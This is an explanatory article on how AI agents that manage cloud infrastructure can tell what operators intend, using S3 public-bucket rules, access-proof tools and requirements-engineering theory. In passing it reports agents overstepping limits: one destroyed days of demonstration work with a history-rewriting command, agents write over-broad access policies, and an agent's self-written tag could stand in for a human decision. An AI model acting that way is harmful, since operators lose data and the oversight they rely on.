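# Specifying user intent for AI agents that act on infrastructure

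## What an infrastructure agent sees and what its operator knows

Specifying intent for an infrastructure agent means telling it what the systems it touches are for, in a form that it can act on and others can check. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools that read and change cloud infrastructure, meaning the rented servers, networks, databases and file stores behind an online service. The operator is the person or team that runs the infrastructure and gives the agent its task. An agent can easily find out what a resource does by reading its settings, but it often can't tell from them what the resource is for. A file store open to the internet may hold the pictures for a public website or may be leaking customer records, and its settings can be identical in both cases.

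### Resources, policies and credentials

A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud rents out computing as resources, such as virtual machines, databases and file storage. An engineer or a program sends requests to the provider's application programming interface (API), a fixed set of operations for creating, reading, changing and deleting resources, and the provider carries them out on its own hardware. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of making these requests into four: code libraries, typed commands, files that describe the wanted resources, and clicks in a web console. All four result in the same API calls.

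A bucket is a named container for files in cloud storage, with its own access rules. Each file has a web address, so a bucket can supply images to a website without a server in between if the access rules let visitors' browsers read them. According to AWS's *General purpose buckets overview*, buckets and their files are private by default. An engineer can open them with a bucket policy, a short document that lists who may perform which operations on which files, or with an access control list, a legacy mechanism that does the same. Four more settings, called Block Public Access, can override both. These rules are all part of the bucket's configuration, the settings that the platform executes.

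A person or program calls the API with a credential, typically a secret key or token that proves the caller's identity. The provider checks that identity's permissions and accepts or refuses the call. These permissions are static, meaning they apply to every task until an administrator changes them. An engineer who manages forty buckets may well have a credential that can make any of them public, though no single task requires such broad access.

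Ownership has a technical meaning on these platforms. AWS explains that a bucket's owner is the account that created it, not the individual user who issued the command. An agent that looks up the owner therefore gets an account, which several teams may share. The configuration might not identify the owner in the ordinary sense, the person or team responsible for the bucket.

### Infrastructure as code

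Many operators describe the resources they want in text files and let a tool make the API calls, instead of clicking through a console. Engineers call this infrastructure as code, and HashiCorp's Terraform is the most popular tool for it. An operator's file might describe one bucket, its policy and its blocking settings. Terraform keeps a state file that links each entry in the operator's files to a real object at the provider. According to HashiCorp's *State*, Terraform updates the state file to match the real infrastructure before any operation.

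HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* describes how the plan command compares the written configuration with the refreshed state and lists every resource that Terraform would create, change or destroy. Terraform makes these changes only when the apply command runs. In HashiCorp's example, the first plan lists four resources to add and none to change or destroy. After the engineer alters one input value, the second plan shows that Terraform will delete and recreate a resource.

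The machine-readable version of that second plan has a field for the reason behind the action, and its value is "replace_because_cannot_update". This explains why Terraform would replace the resource instead of editing it, but not why anybody wanted the new value. Previews in general have the same limit, because Terraform compares the infrastructure with the file. If the file describes a public bucket that ought to be private, the plan will correctly show that opening the bucket makes the infrastructure match the file.

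A preview is also useful only if someone has a chance to review it before the changes are made. When an engineer runs the apply command without a saved plan, Terraform shows a new plan and waits for approval. When the engineer supplies a saved plan, Terraform executes it without asking, an option HashiCorp notes is mainly for automation. In an automated pipeline, any human review therefore has to happen before the apply step.

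### The agent's loop

*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes a loop of observing, planning and executing. Given a task, the agent first reads the current state by listing the buckets, fetching a policy and opening the configuration files. The model then works out a next step from that text and the operator's request. It calls a tool, such as one that replaces a bucket policy, and the provider's reply, whether success or an error, goes into the model's input for the next round. The loop ends when the model judges the task done. Everything the agent knows about this particular company comes from its instructions, the conversation or the tool results. These don't include a decision that colleagues made in a meeting unless somebody wrote it down where a tool can reach it.

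The loop itself also doesn't distinguish a grave step from a trivial one. In the talk *When AI Agents Meet Production Infrastructure*, Bell, an engineer at the toolmaker Pulumi, describes how an agent trying to remove one file from a code repository's history destroyed several days of demonstration work. Bell writes on a slide that, to the agent, the command was "Just a tool call." This is one engineer's anecdote, but the mechanism is general, because deleting a bucket and listing its contents both reach the provider as API calls.

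In mid-2025, Yang and colleagues built a laboratory prototype of such an agent for each of the four routes and tested them on virtual machines in Azure. They used models of the GPT-4 generation, and the results are now of historical interest. The command-line and Terraform agents succeeded in every trial of creating machines, while the web console agent succeeded in a third. The Terraform agent also succeeded in only a third of trials when updating existing machines, which the researchers attributed to a state file too large for the model to take in.

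Providers have since turned this access into a product. In July 2026, Li and colleagues cited services from Azure, AWS and Google that let agents operate and troubleshoot cloud systems, and interfaces from infrastructure-as-code toolmakers that connect language models to configuration workflows. On 6 May 2026, AWS (2026) announced the general availability of a managed server that gives coding agents access to its services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. AWS presents permission rules, metrics and an audit log of calls as the means of control. AWS (2026) also launched a companion toolkit with more than 40 packaged procedures for agents, covering areas that include storage and infrastructure as code.

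The breadth of this access matters more here than the number of products. A single tool on the server can execute any of over 15,000 API operations with the user's existing credentials. AWS acknowledges in the same post that agents asked to build infrastructure tend to choose the command line over infrastructure as code, and to write access policies "far broader than necessary". A typed command usually takes effect immediately, with no plan for anyone to read. The list of products doesn't show how many operators let agents change live systems this way.

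### Three public buckets and a broken image

Suppose a company has three buckets that anyone on the internet can read. The first, marketing-assets, holds the images for its website. The second, customer-exports, holds personal data. Nobody has recorded the purpose of the third, analytics-staging. All three have the same policy and the same blocking settings. Public access is right for the first and a serious leak for the second. An agent that reads only the settings cannot tell which is true of the third. The names are only hints that somebody once typed, and the platform does not check that they match the contents.

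Now an operator comes to the agent with a separate request. The images on a new site return "access denied"; please fix this.

The error alone does little to identify the cause. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3* covers about ten types of causes, including bucket policies, encryption settings, network rules and organization-wide policies. AWS gives a detailed reason only to callers from the same account or organization. Website visitors belong to neither, so the operator can pass on only the generic error message. The agent could try to fetch an image itself, but if it uses a credential from inside the account, its request may well succeed even though public requests fail.

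One likely cause is that the bucket is new. Since April 2023, AWS has switched on all four blocking settings for every new bucket. If so, the agent can make the images load by turning off the relevant blocks and adding a policy that lets anyone read the files. Or it can leave the bucket closed and put a content delivery network in front of it, a service that fetches files from the bucket and passes them on to visitors. With CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network, the bucket policy admits only the CloudFront service acting for one named distribution (one configured instance of the network). AWS's *Restrict access to an Amazon S3 origin* gives the policy text. AWS recommends this second route for websites, partly because buckets in website mode cannot serve files over an encrypted connection.

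Either fix would satisfy the operator's complaint, so testing whether the images load cannot show which fix was right. The choice depends on business context, meaning the facts about purpose, data, customers, contracts and plans that determine whether a setting is right. The request contains none of these facts.

- Whether the bucket holds only the site's images, or also drafts, backups or files that customers uploaded.
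- Who the site's audience is. If it is for staff or paying customers, both fixes are wrong.
- Whether the site has launched. Before a product announcement, "access denied" may be exactly what the marketing team wants.
- Whether somebody chose to block public access or merely never changed the default.
- Whether company rules or a customer contract forbid public buckets, even for harmless files.
- Whether the site already has a content delivery network, and whether its pages link to that or to the bucket directly.
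- Whether the arrangement has to last for years or for an afternoon's test.

The agent can look up some of this. A few read-only calls would show whether a CloudFront distribution exists, and listing the bucket would show the file names. The fourth fact is harder to determine, because the blocking settings have the same values whether a security engineer insisted on them or nobody thought about them. The settings on an open bucket don't show whether anyone chose them deliberately either.

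The content delivery network is often the cautious choice, since it keeps the blocks in place and gives visitors a single way in. But AWS's sample policy lets CloudFront read every file in the bucket. If a spreadsheet of customer addresses is stored with the images, a visitor who has its URL may be able to fetch it through the network. So the agent needs the first fact on the list whichever fix it chooses.

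AWS's troubleshooting advice does not supply these facts either. When a denial stems from an organization-wide resource policy, AWS advises finding the statement that denies access and removing it. The steps do not include finding out why a colleague wrote the statement. That is reasonable for an engineer who has already established that the access should exist, but an agent following the same steps may not have established this.

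### Whose intention, and in what sense

Several parties may want different things from that bucket. The operator wants the images to load, probably today. The resource owner may be another team, which put unreleased material in the bucket on the understanding that it was private. The security team may accept public files if they are served through the content delivery network. The organization also has obligations that none of the three has in mind, such as a promise to a customer about where data may appear.

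Li and colleagues find this division of responsibility ordinary. Within one cloud customer, one team may repair the network while another adjusts computing capacity and a third sets security policy. Each team knows its own purpose, but the provider receives only individual API calls, without the purpose behind them. In their example, one agent intends to remove a virtual machine permanently, while another intends to destroy the same machine and build a replacement. Both act within their instructions, and whether a machine exists at the end depends on the timing of their calls and retries.

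*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) ties intent to the content of a request, which software can enforce. It leaves aside the user's state of mind, which nobody can observe. Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it in trusted conversation input, excluding text in attachments or tool output. Inferred intent is a classifier's or parser's interpretation of that request. Authorized intent is the part of the inferred request that remains after the system applies its static policy, permission scopes, workspace limits and risk rules.

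In the example, the expressed intent is that the images return "access denied" and the agent should fix this. The inferred intent could be "let anyone read this bucket" or "let visitors to the site see its images." If an organization-wide rule forbids public buckets, the authorized intent can't include making the bucket public. If the company has no such rule and the operator's credential can make any bucket public, the first reading is authorized in full. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that an over-broad reading can stay within static permissions and still exceed what the user asked for.

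Network engineers use "intent" in a sense closer to purpose. In *Intent-Based Networking*, Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022) define it as a set of operational goals and outcomes, declared without saying how to achieve them. By that definition, only "let visitors to the site see its images" would count as intent, and opening the bucket would be configuration. They add that networks "are not clairvoyant" and that somebody still has to communicate the goals.

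## What access settings establish and what they leave out

Software can prove mathematically who can access a bucket in Amazon S3, the AWS storage service. S3 has an exact definition of "public", and AWS has tools that apply it without the customer's help. These checks don't establish whether anyone wanted that access, so AWS asks the customer.

### When S3 counts a bucket as public

S3 has separate tests for whether an access control list or a bucket policy is public. An access control list is public if it grants any permission to either of two predefined groups: everyone on the internet, or everyone signed in to AWS under any account. The second group includes other companies' engineers as well as the operator's own.

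Bucket policies are harder to judge because they can include conditions. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 treats a policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values. A fixed value contains no wildcard and no variable that the platform fills in later. It might identify an account, a user, a range of network addresses, or a virtual private cloud (VPC), which is a customer's private network inside AWS.

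One of AWS's examples is a policy that lets any caller upload files, provided that the request comes from a VPC whose identifier matches a pattern. An engineer can make the policy non-public by changing a single line:

```
Public:      "Condition": {"StringLike":   {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-*"}}
Non-public:  "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-91237329"}}
```

The asterisk stands for any run of characters. Every VPC identifier starts with "vpc-", so anybody with an AWS account can set up a network that satisfies the original condition. Only one network satisfies the corrected condition. Both versions list the permitted caller as "*", meaning anyone, so an agent that only searched for that symbol would report the corrected policy as public too.

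Network addresses need a separate rule because a policy could list hundreds of fixed ranges that together cover the whole internet. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* that AWS therefore counts the addresses a policy admits and sets the threshold at 2^24, or 16,777,216. They chose this threshold after talking to customers, since a single company can own a block of that size. In their worked example, AWS first sets aside a statement that admits only one known account. The remaining statements admit 50,331,648 addresses, so the policy is public. A policy that admitted sixteen million addresses would count as non-public, even if the files were meant for a department of twelve people.

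The same researchers, who work at AWS, write that the company's definition had to match customers' intuitions about public access, be precise enough for a proof, and need no additional information from the customer. AWS set the last requirement because it wanted a protection that anyone could switch on with one click, and it means the definition can't depend on what a bucket is for. AWS left business context out on purpose, which seems the right choice for a safety switch that works the same way for millions of customers.

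### Four settings that override a grant

That switch is Block Public Access. An engineer can use its four settings in any combination on a bucket or on a whole account.

| Setting | Effect on new public grants | Effect on existing public grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlockPublicAcls | S3 rejects requests that include a public access control list | None |
| IgnorePublicAcls | S3 accepts them but disregards them | S3 disregards them |
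| BlockPublicPolicy | S3 rejects a new bucket policy that allows public access | None |
| RestrictPublicBuckets | S3 accepts the policy but admits only AWS services and authorized users in the owner's account | The same restriction applies |

Administrators can also block public access for an entire organization, but only by applying all four settings together. When settings differ between levels, S3 applies the most restrictive combination, so a bucket with its own blocks off stays closed to the public if the account or the organization has them on.

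If the account blocks public access, the agent fixing the broken images can switch off the bucket's own blocks and the images will stay broken for visitors. The obvious next step, switching off the account's blocks, would remove account-level protection from every bucket the account owns, in every region.

The default blocks on public access apply to buckets created on or after 28 April 2023, according to *ACCT.08*, an entry in AWS's security guidance. A single mistaken policy could open an older bucket. To make a newer one public, a person or script has to switch off the relevant blocks and add a grant. A public bucket from 2024 is therefore slightly better evidence that someone meant to open it than one from 2019, but it isn't strong evidence, because a copied template can take both steps without anyone thinking about them.

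The blocks do not change the stored grants. If an engineer added a public policy and a colleague later blocked it, the policy is still there, and removing the block makes the bucket public again. An agent could easily miss this with access control lists. While IgnorePublicAcls is on, a request for a bucket's list returns the permissions that S3 is enforcing, which can differ from the stored list. The agent might find nothing public in the reply, remove the block, and put a public grant back into effect that the reply did not show.

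Adding a public statement to a bucket policy can also cut off access that the policy already granted. AWS describes a policy with three statements, which admit an AWS logging service, a partner's account and the general public. With RestrictPublicBuckets on, S3 admits only the logging service. The public statement makes the whole policy public, so the partner loses access too, until somebody deletes that statement. If an agent adds such a statement to make images load on a bucket where RestrictPublicBuckets is on and BlockPublicPolicy is off, the images will still fail to load and the partner will lose access.

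Google Cloud and Azure have similar settings. Google calls its version public access prevention, and administrators can enforce it on one bucket or across an organization. Azure's version applies to a storage account and blocks anonymous access to everything in it.

### Proving who has access

Nobody can reliably work out interactions like these by reading a policy line by line. AWS uses a tool called Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe in detail. It translates a policy into a logical formula over the properties of a request, such as who is calling, what action they want and which file it concerns. If the allow statements translate to A1, A2 and so on, and the deny statements to D1, D2 and so on, the whole policy becomes

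(A1 or A2 or ...) and not (D1 or D2 or ...)

The formula is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Zelkova then passes it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values could make a formula true. If the solver proves that no request from an outsider can satisfy the formula, the policy lets no outsider in. The proof covers every possible request without listing them.

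The Zelkova paper illustrates this with a university course. One policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Another lets everybody read everything in the course folder but denies students the answers. Zelkova can prove that the second policy allows everything the first does. The second policy also allows much more. Its deny statement covers only students, so anyone else on the internet can read the answers, along with the class roster if that is in the folder. Some AWS customers had written their own checks that search policies for suspicious patterns, but the paper notes that these checks are unsound because they ignore part of what the policy language means.

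In a sample of a million policy questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" when a solver runs out of time or a policy contains something it can't handle, so an agent that relies on it needs a rule for that case.

Zelkova includes ready-made checks for common problems such as public access. For anything more specific, a person has to state the property to prove. In the university example, the administrator and the security lead decide that requests to read the course files should come only from the university's own VPC. They write this as a second policy, and Zelkova checks whether the real policy allows any request that the second one doesn't. The proof only compares the two policies, so the administrator and the security lead have to work out what the university intends and express it in the second policy.

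*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) observes that few customers have the skill for this. The researchers therefore replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". AWS launched the resulting tool, IAM Access Analyzer, in December 2019 (IAM, or Identity and Access Management, is the AWS permission system). It produces a short list of findings, each describing one kind of caller that has access. The researchers wanted the list to be sound, meaning that every access the policy allows falls under some finding, and also as specific and short as possible.

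They work through a policy with three statements.

- Allow requests from VPC a or VPC b.
- Allow requests from organization 2.
- Deny requests from VPC b unless they come from organization 1.

The policy mentions two VPCs and two organizations. Adding "any other" to each gives three networks and three organizations, or nine combinations. Zelkova finds that the policy allows five. Access Analyzer summarizes these in three findings: anyone in VPC a, anyone in organization 2, and anyone who is both in VPC b and in organization 1. It starts with the broadest description, any network and any organization. It keeps a description if some permitted request fits it but fits none of its narrower versions. Otherwise, it splits the description into those narrower versions and checks each one the same way.

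The middle finding is slightly too broad, since the policy denies a caller from organization 2 who uses VPC b. The researchers accept this because a customer who reviews a list that errs toward more access and finds every item acceptable can be confident about the whole policy.

The evaluation covered 165 of the more complicated policies in real use. All but one finding took under 430 milliseconds to compute, and for 85% of the policies the list of findings was at most half as long as it could have been. The evaluation did not test whether customers then correctly sorted the findings into wanted and unwanted access.

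AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3* states that findings can take up to 30 minutes to reflect a changed bucket policy and up to six hours to reflect changed account-level Block Public Access settings. An agent that checks its work immediately may therefore read old results. In rare cases, Access Analyzer and Block Public Access also classify a bucket differently. For example, if a policy grants public access to an action that S3 doesn't support, Block Public Access counts the bucket as public in case S3 adds that action later, but Access Analyzer does not.

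Google's nearest equivalent is Policy Analyzer, which reports who has which access to a resource. On Azure, Microsoft Defender for Cloud flags storage accounts that allow public access.

### Where AWS asks a person

Andrew Gacek, one of the AWS scientists behind Access Analyzer, writes in *Access Control Verification for Everyone* that the service discovers security properties automatically and "then asks customers which ones are intended".

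AWS's guidance divides the work the same way. *Review IAM Access Analyzer findings* tells users to determine whether the access in each finding is intentional. *How to prioritize IAM Access Analyzer findings* has one heading that reads "Is the public access intended?" and another for unintended access. The user archives the finding if the access is intended and otherwise narrows the policy, for instance to callers from the company's own organization. The post has no procedure for telling which case applies. Its example of intended access is a bucket that hosts images for a website, and it assumes the reader knows which bucket that is.

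AWS describes archiving as a way to "acknowledge and record your intent". A finding is active until someone reviews it, and archiving it confirms that the access is intended. For marketing-assets, customer-exports and analytics-staging, Access Analyzer would produce three findings that differ only in the bucket's name. A person who knows the company would archive the first, remove the access reported in the second, and probably have to ask a colleague about the third.

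An archived finding is worth reading for an agent because it records that a person thought outsiders should have access, which the access settings don't show. The console lists the bucket, how access is granted, the level of access, any outside account and the status, but not what the files are or why the person thought outsiders should have them.

Archiving can also happen automatically. For the website's images, AWS suggests a rule that archives old and new findings for a bucket with a given name. If somebody later opened the bucket to public uploads, a rule that matched only the name would archive that finding too. AWS regards public uploads as more serious than public reading, and its Trusted Advisor service gives a red warning for uploads and a yellow one for reading.

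AWS encourages customers to work through the findings until none are active, so that any new finding indicates a recent change. This works for changes to policies, but if a colleague uploads a customer list to marketing-assets, the policies stay the same and no new finding appears.

### Two buckets with the same settings

AWS could not remove this step by improving its analysis of access settings. The settings of marketing-assets and customer-exports are identical, so any rule that assigns actions based only on those settings will assign the same action to both buckets. But marketing-assets should stay open and customer-exports should be closed, so that action will be wrong for at least one of them.

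The argument holds whether f is a ten-line script, a solver or the most capable language model available. A better model may choose a better action for s, but it still has to choose one action for two cases that need different ones. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the rule closes such buckets with probability p, it is wrong about marketing-assets with probability p and about customer-exports with probability 1 − p, so the two error probabilities always add up to one.

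Rules of this kind can still be useful. How often such a rule errs depends on how common each case is. If one in a hundred public buckets with these settings is a leak, a rule that leaves them all open is right 99 times out of 100. It may still be a bad rule, because the two possible mistakes, leaving a leak open and breaking a web page, do very different amounts of harm. If, for illustration, a leak does a thousand times as much harm as a broken page, closing every such bucket does less harm on average once more than about one in a thousand is a leak. AWS follows a rule of this sort when it blocks public access on new buckets, which is sensible because a new bucket has no visitors yet. An agent that applied the same rule to an existing company's buckets would take down its website.

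An agent can also ask the resource owner instead of opening or closing access. This suits both buckets because it supplies the missing fact before anyone changes anything. The settings alone are not enough to choose correctly between open and closed, and Access Analyzer avoids that choice by showing its findings to a person.

### Requirements and domain knowledge

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models had access to cloud accounts. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with working out what a system should achieve. In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which explained how a customer's wishes relate to the instructions for a machine.

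The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarizes their definitions. A requirement describes how the customer wants the machine to change the world. Domain knowledge describes how the world is regardless of what the machine does. A specification also describes something the customer wants, but in terms engineers can implement directly. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that a specification gives the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings.

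With R for the requirements, K for the domain knowledge and S for the specification, the relation between them, as *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives it, is

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that one can prove the right side from the left side. The specification satisfies the requirements only in combination with facts about the world.

A bucket's access settings correspond to S. S3 can execute them without knowing what the bucket holds, just as Jackson's implementer can build the machine without knowing more about its surroundings.

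- R: visitors to the site can see its images, and no outsider can read personal data from this bucket.
- S: anyone can read every file in this bucket.
- K, for marketing-assets: the site's pages load their images from this bucket, and it holds no personal data.

Here R follows from K and S. For customer-exports, K is instead that the bucket holds customers' personal data. With the same S, this means outsiders can read personal data, which contradicts R. Zave and Jackson, quoted in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015), also require a proof that the specification is consistent with the environment. Together, the two proofs guarantee that K, S and R are consistent, which they are not for customer-exports.

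Zelkova proves statements about S, and a Terraform plan compares the real infrastructure with a written version of S. Neither takes K as an input, so neither can prove R, however good its analysis.

Even when S3 counts a policy as "non-public", whether the policy is safe depends on K. The corrected policy earlier admits one VPC, vpc-91237329, and S3 counts it as non-public because that is a fixed value. The policy is probably fine if the company owns that VPC, but if the VPC belongs to a contractor whose engagement ended last year, the policy lets an outsider upload files and S3 still counts it as non-public. In the university example, the administrator trusts requests from a certain VPC because the university owns it, but Zelkova does not check whether that piece of domain knowledge is true.

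K can also change while S stays the same. Marketing-assets stopped satisfying its requirement when the colleague uploaded the customer list, even though nobody had changed a setting.

### Why the missing facts cannot all be written in advance

If the settings lack K, an operator might try to supply all of it beforehand in a document of facts and instructions that covers everything the agent could run into. Economists call the ideal version of such a document a complete contingent contract, which states what each party should do in every possible circumstance. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) reports that, in economists' experience, contracts that attempt this end up complex and strange.

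In the broken image example, at least seven facts bear on the right fix, from the contents of the bucket to the terms of customer contracts. Even if each had only two possible values, the operator would have to provide for 128 combinations for one bucket and one kind of request. Many of them would never come up. The operator would also have to foresee each one, and people often don't discover that a fact matters until something goes wrong.

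Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers of AI systems face the same difficulty. The objective a designer specifies, such as a reward for the system to maximize, differs from what people value in cases that nobody wrote down. Contracts between people, they write, are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete". People manage anyway because they can also rely on things outside the contract, such as law, custom and shared expectations about what the parties must have meant. A web contractor asked to fix some images knows, without a clause saying so, that publishing the client's customer list isn't part of the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI systems that can connect an incomplete instruction to the norms around it in this way.

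The comparison with contracts is imperfect because much of the economic literature concerns employees and suppliers who have their own interests and may exploit a gap in the contract. An infrastructure agent can fail without any such motive, just because it lacks a fact. But the reasons for leaving a contract incomplete also apply to an agent's instructions, since foreseeing everything is hard and writing it all down takes effort, whatever the other party's motives.

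The "maybe" in the claim also matters. An operator who can't specify everything can still record one important fact. "This bucket holds personal data" leaves most of the 128 combinations unspecified, but it is enough to rule out making customer-exports public.

### Names, comments and change history

One could object that the argument about identical settings doesn't apply to any real agent, because agents can also read bucket names, comments in configuration files and the history of changes to those files, all of which carry traces of what people meant. The three example buckets come from *The Bucket Is Public. Was It Supposed to Be?* (Paranj, 2026), a blog post by the developer of a tool for checking declared purposes. The post opens with an engineer who accepts a public bucket largely because of its name.

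The objection is partly right. A rule that also checks names can distinguish marketing-assets from customer-exports, so the argument no longer applies to that pair. It still applies to any two situations that match on everything the rule checks. Two companies might each have a public bucket called marketing-assets, with the same comment in the configuration file. One company already sells the product in the pictures, while the other won't announce its product until next Thursday. If that date is only in the marketing team's calendar, nothing in the buckets or their histories distinguishes the two cases. Giving the agent more information makes such pairs rarer, but it can distinguish a given pair only if it has a fact that differs between them.

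These traces can also be wrong, and each kind has its own way of misleading.

S3 doesn't let anyone rename a bucket, so a name can describe a purpose the bucket stopped serving years ago. A bucket called test-uploads may now serve half the company's website. An engineer who reuses a public bucket's configuration may also copy its comment, "public on purpose, serves website images", and the new bucket will work even if the comment is wrong about it.

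Change history is often the best of the three, since it can connect a setting to a named person, a date and sometimes a reason. But the reason reflects what that person believed at the time. An engineer who wrote "open bucket for launch" may not have known that a subfolder contained backups. And if someone made the change in the web console, the configuration files have no record of it. The provider's audit log may show who made the change and when, but not why, because the API call has no field for a reason.

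Names, comments and history are evidence about K, so an agent can use them to estimate what a bucket is for and will be right much of the time. Paranj's engineer did the same, but he also knew the company's website. Paranj points out that a different engineer reviewing the same bucket a year later, without that knowledge, may reach a different conclusion.

### When the purpose is itself a setting

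Tags are a stronger objection to the claim that configuration can't show what a resource is for. A tag is a label, made up of a key and a value, that an engineer attaches to a resource. AWS stores a bucket's tags with the bucket and returns them through the same API as its other settings, so they are configuration by any ordinary definition. If marketing-assets has the tag "data-classification: public" and customer-exports has "data-classification: pii" (for personally identifiable information), their configurations do show how the two buckets differ in purpose.

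The settings that a platform executes when it decides whether to serve a file (policies, access control lists and blocks) do not record the purpose behind them. But somebody can record that purpose where the agent can read it, for example in a tag or, less informatively, in an archived finding. Operators can therefore reduce the gap between settings and purpose, and how much of it remains depends largely on what they write down.

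A record can't establish that it is true. Paranj acknowledges that, under his own approach, a bucket tagged as public data will pass the check even if it contains personal data. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the tag is a statement of K, which is about the world outside the machine. S3 will serve the file of customer addresses to any visitor whether the tag is right or wrong. To check the tag, somebody has to look at the files or ask the people who put them there.

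It also matters who wrote the record, especially once agents can write tags. Suppose an agent finds that analytics-staging is public and has no tag, so it adds "data-classification: public". The next agent finds a public bucket with a matching tag and sees no reason to ask anyone. But the tag only repeats the settings that the first agent read, and no person has decided whether the bucket should be public.

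## Inferring intent from the request and its surroundings

Nobody has recorded what the analytics-staging bucket is for. An agent deciding whether the bucket should stay public can ask somebody, or it can infer the answer from the request and the evidence people have left around the bucket. The inference will be wrong if that evidence is misleading or lacks the deciding fact.

### What an agent can consult

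The request states the outcome the operator wants, such as images that load in the broken-image example. What the operator left out is harder to interpret. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, observes that people who write tasks routinely omit requirements they expect any reader to infer. An operator who leaves out a ban on publishing customer data is expecting the agent to infer it, so the agent shouldn't take the omission as permission. But the operator may also have left out the launch date because they didn't realize it mattered, and the agent can't distinguish these two kinds of omission from the text alone.

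Beyond the request, an agent can look in at least seven places.

| Source | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource name | The purpose somebody had in mind when creating the bucket | The purpose may have changed since |
| Stored contents | What kind of data the bucket holds today | A harmless-looking file may be confidential, and tomorrow's upload may differ |
| Access logs | Who fetches which files | Strangers copying leaked files also appear as successful requests |
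| Code comments | An engineer's stated reason for a setting | Engineers copy comments along with code |
| Change history | Who changed a setting, when and sometimes why | The reason may rest on a mistaken belief |
| Tickets and chat | The discussion behind a change, including objections | A later decision, made elsewhere, may have reversed it |
| Existing state | What people have chosen, or at least put up with | It also contains accidents, defaults and leftovers |

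Access logs are the best of these for finding out whether anyone depends on a bucket's public access, but S3 keeps them only if somebody has turned them on. Each line records one request, with the caller's network address, the file and, if the browser supplied it, the page that linked to the file. If most requests for analytics-staging came from a page on the company's own website, closing the bucket would break that page. That wouldn't show that the responsible people wanted the access, since a contractor may have linked to the bucket without asking anyone.

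Engineers most often record their reasons in tickets and chat. According to Paranj, an engineer's judgment about a public bucket may be recorded in a security dashboard note, a ticket comment, a chat thread, or nowhere. An agent with access to the first three can search them, but it should treat what it finds as evidence, not instructions, because almost anyone in a company can write a ticket. Zhu and Wang make the same distinction when they exclude text in attachments and tool output from expressed intent.

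### Preferences in the existing state

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a theory behind the last row of the table, based on the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot has never watched Alice move around, but she has been walking about the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it. The robot therefore goes around the vase.

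Their algorithm turns this into a calculation. It represents Alice's preferences as a set of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. For any given θ, it works out how probable each possible past is, assuming that Alice nearly always takes the better action when the difference is large and acts almost at random when it is small. It then adds up the pasts that end in the state the robot actually found, s:

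p(s | θ) = sum of p(past | θ) over every past that ends in s

The algorithm looks for the preferences θ that make the observed state most probable, starting from a mild assumption about them. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of these inferred preferences and the task it was given.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated rooms. In one, the robot had no task but found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples and harvested more. Under two rival methods, which penalize a robot for changing things or for closing off future options, the robot also avoided breaking the vase but didn't harvest the apples. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a simpler case, in which a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

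The idea gives an infrastructure agent a good reason to leave working arrangements alone. If the company's website has loaded its images from the marketing-assets bucket for three years, the people who run it presumably want those images to load. An agent that closed the bucket to tidy up would be ignoring that evidence.

### Accidents, defaults and leftovers

The intact vase is informative only because it would probably be broken if Alice didn't care. Many infrastructure settings would look the same whether or not anybody cared. For example, a new S3 bucket blocks public access by default, so finding the block on gives an agent no reason to think anybody chose it.

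In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), a follow-up to the work on Alice, the agent must separate what the user deliberately designed from what they couldn't control. For example, a messy room reveals little about what its owner, Bob, wants if he is too busy to clean it. Likewise, an operator may know that forty buckets need a review but not have had a free week to do it.

The original experiments also exposed problems that matter for a cloud account.

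- Alice never walked near one of the vases, so she had no chance to break it. The algorithm concluded that she hardly cared about vases, and the robot broke it. (It did better when it was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered more possible pasts.) An agent may likewise consider an action that nobody at the company has ever come close to taking, such as switching off the whole account's blocks, and the existing state then says little about how much harm it would do.
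- The result depends on how long the algorithm assumes Alice has been acting. If she has collected two apples in a hundred steps, she can't have wanted apples much. An agent that assumes someone has looked after analytics-staging since 2019 will take seven years of public access as strong approval. If the engineer who created the bucket left the company that same month, those years may contain no decisions at all.
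- In a room with a battery-powered toy train, one battery was gone and the train was running. That fits a person who wants the train to run and also a person who wants fewer batteries, and the algorithm inferred both.

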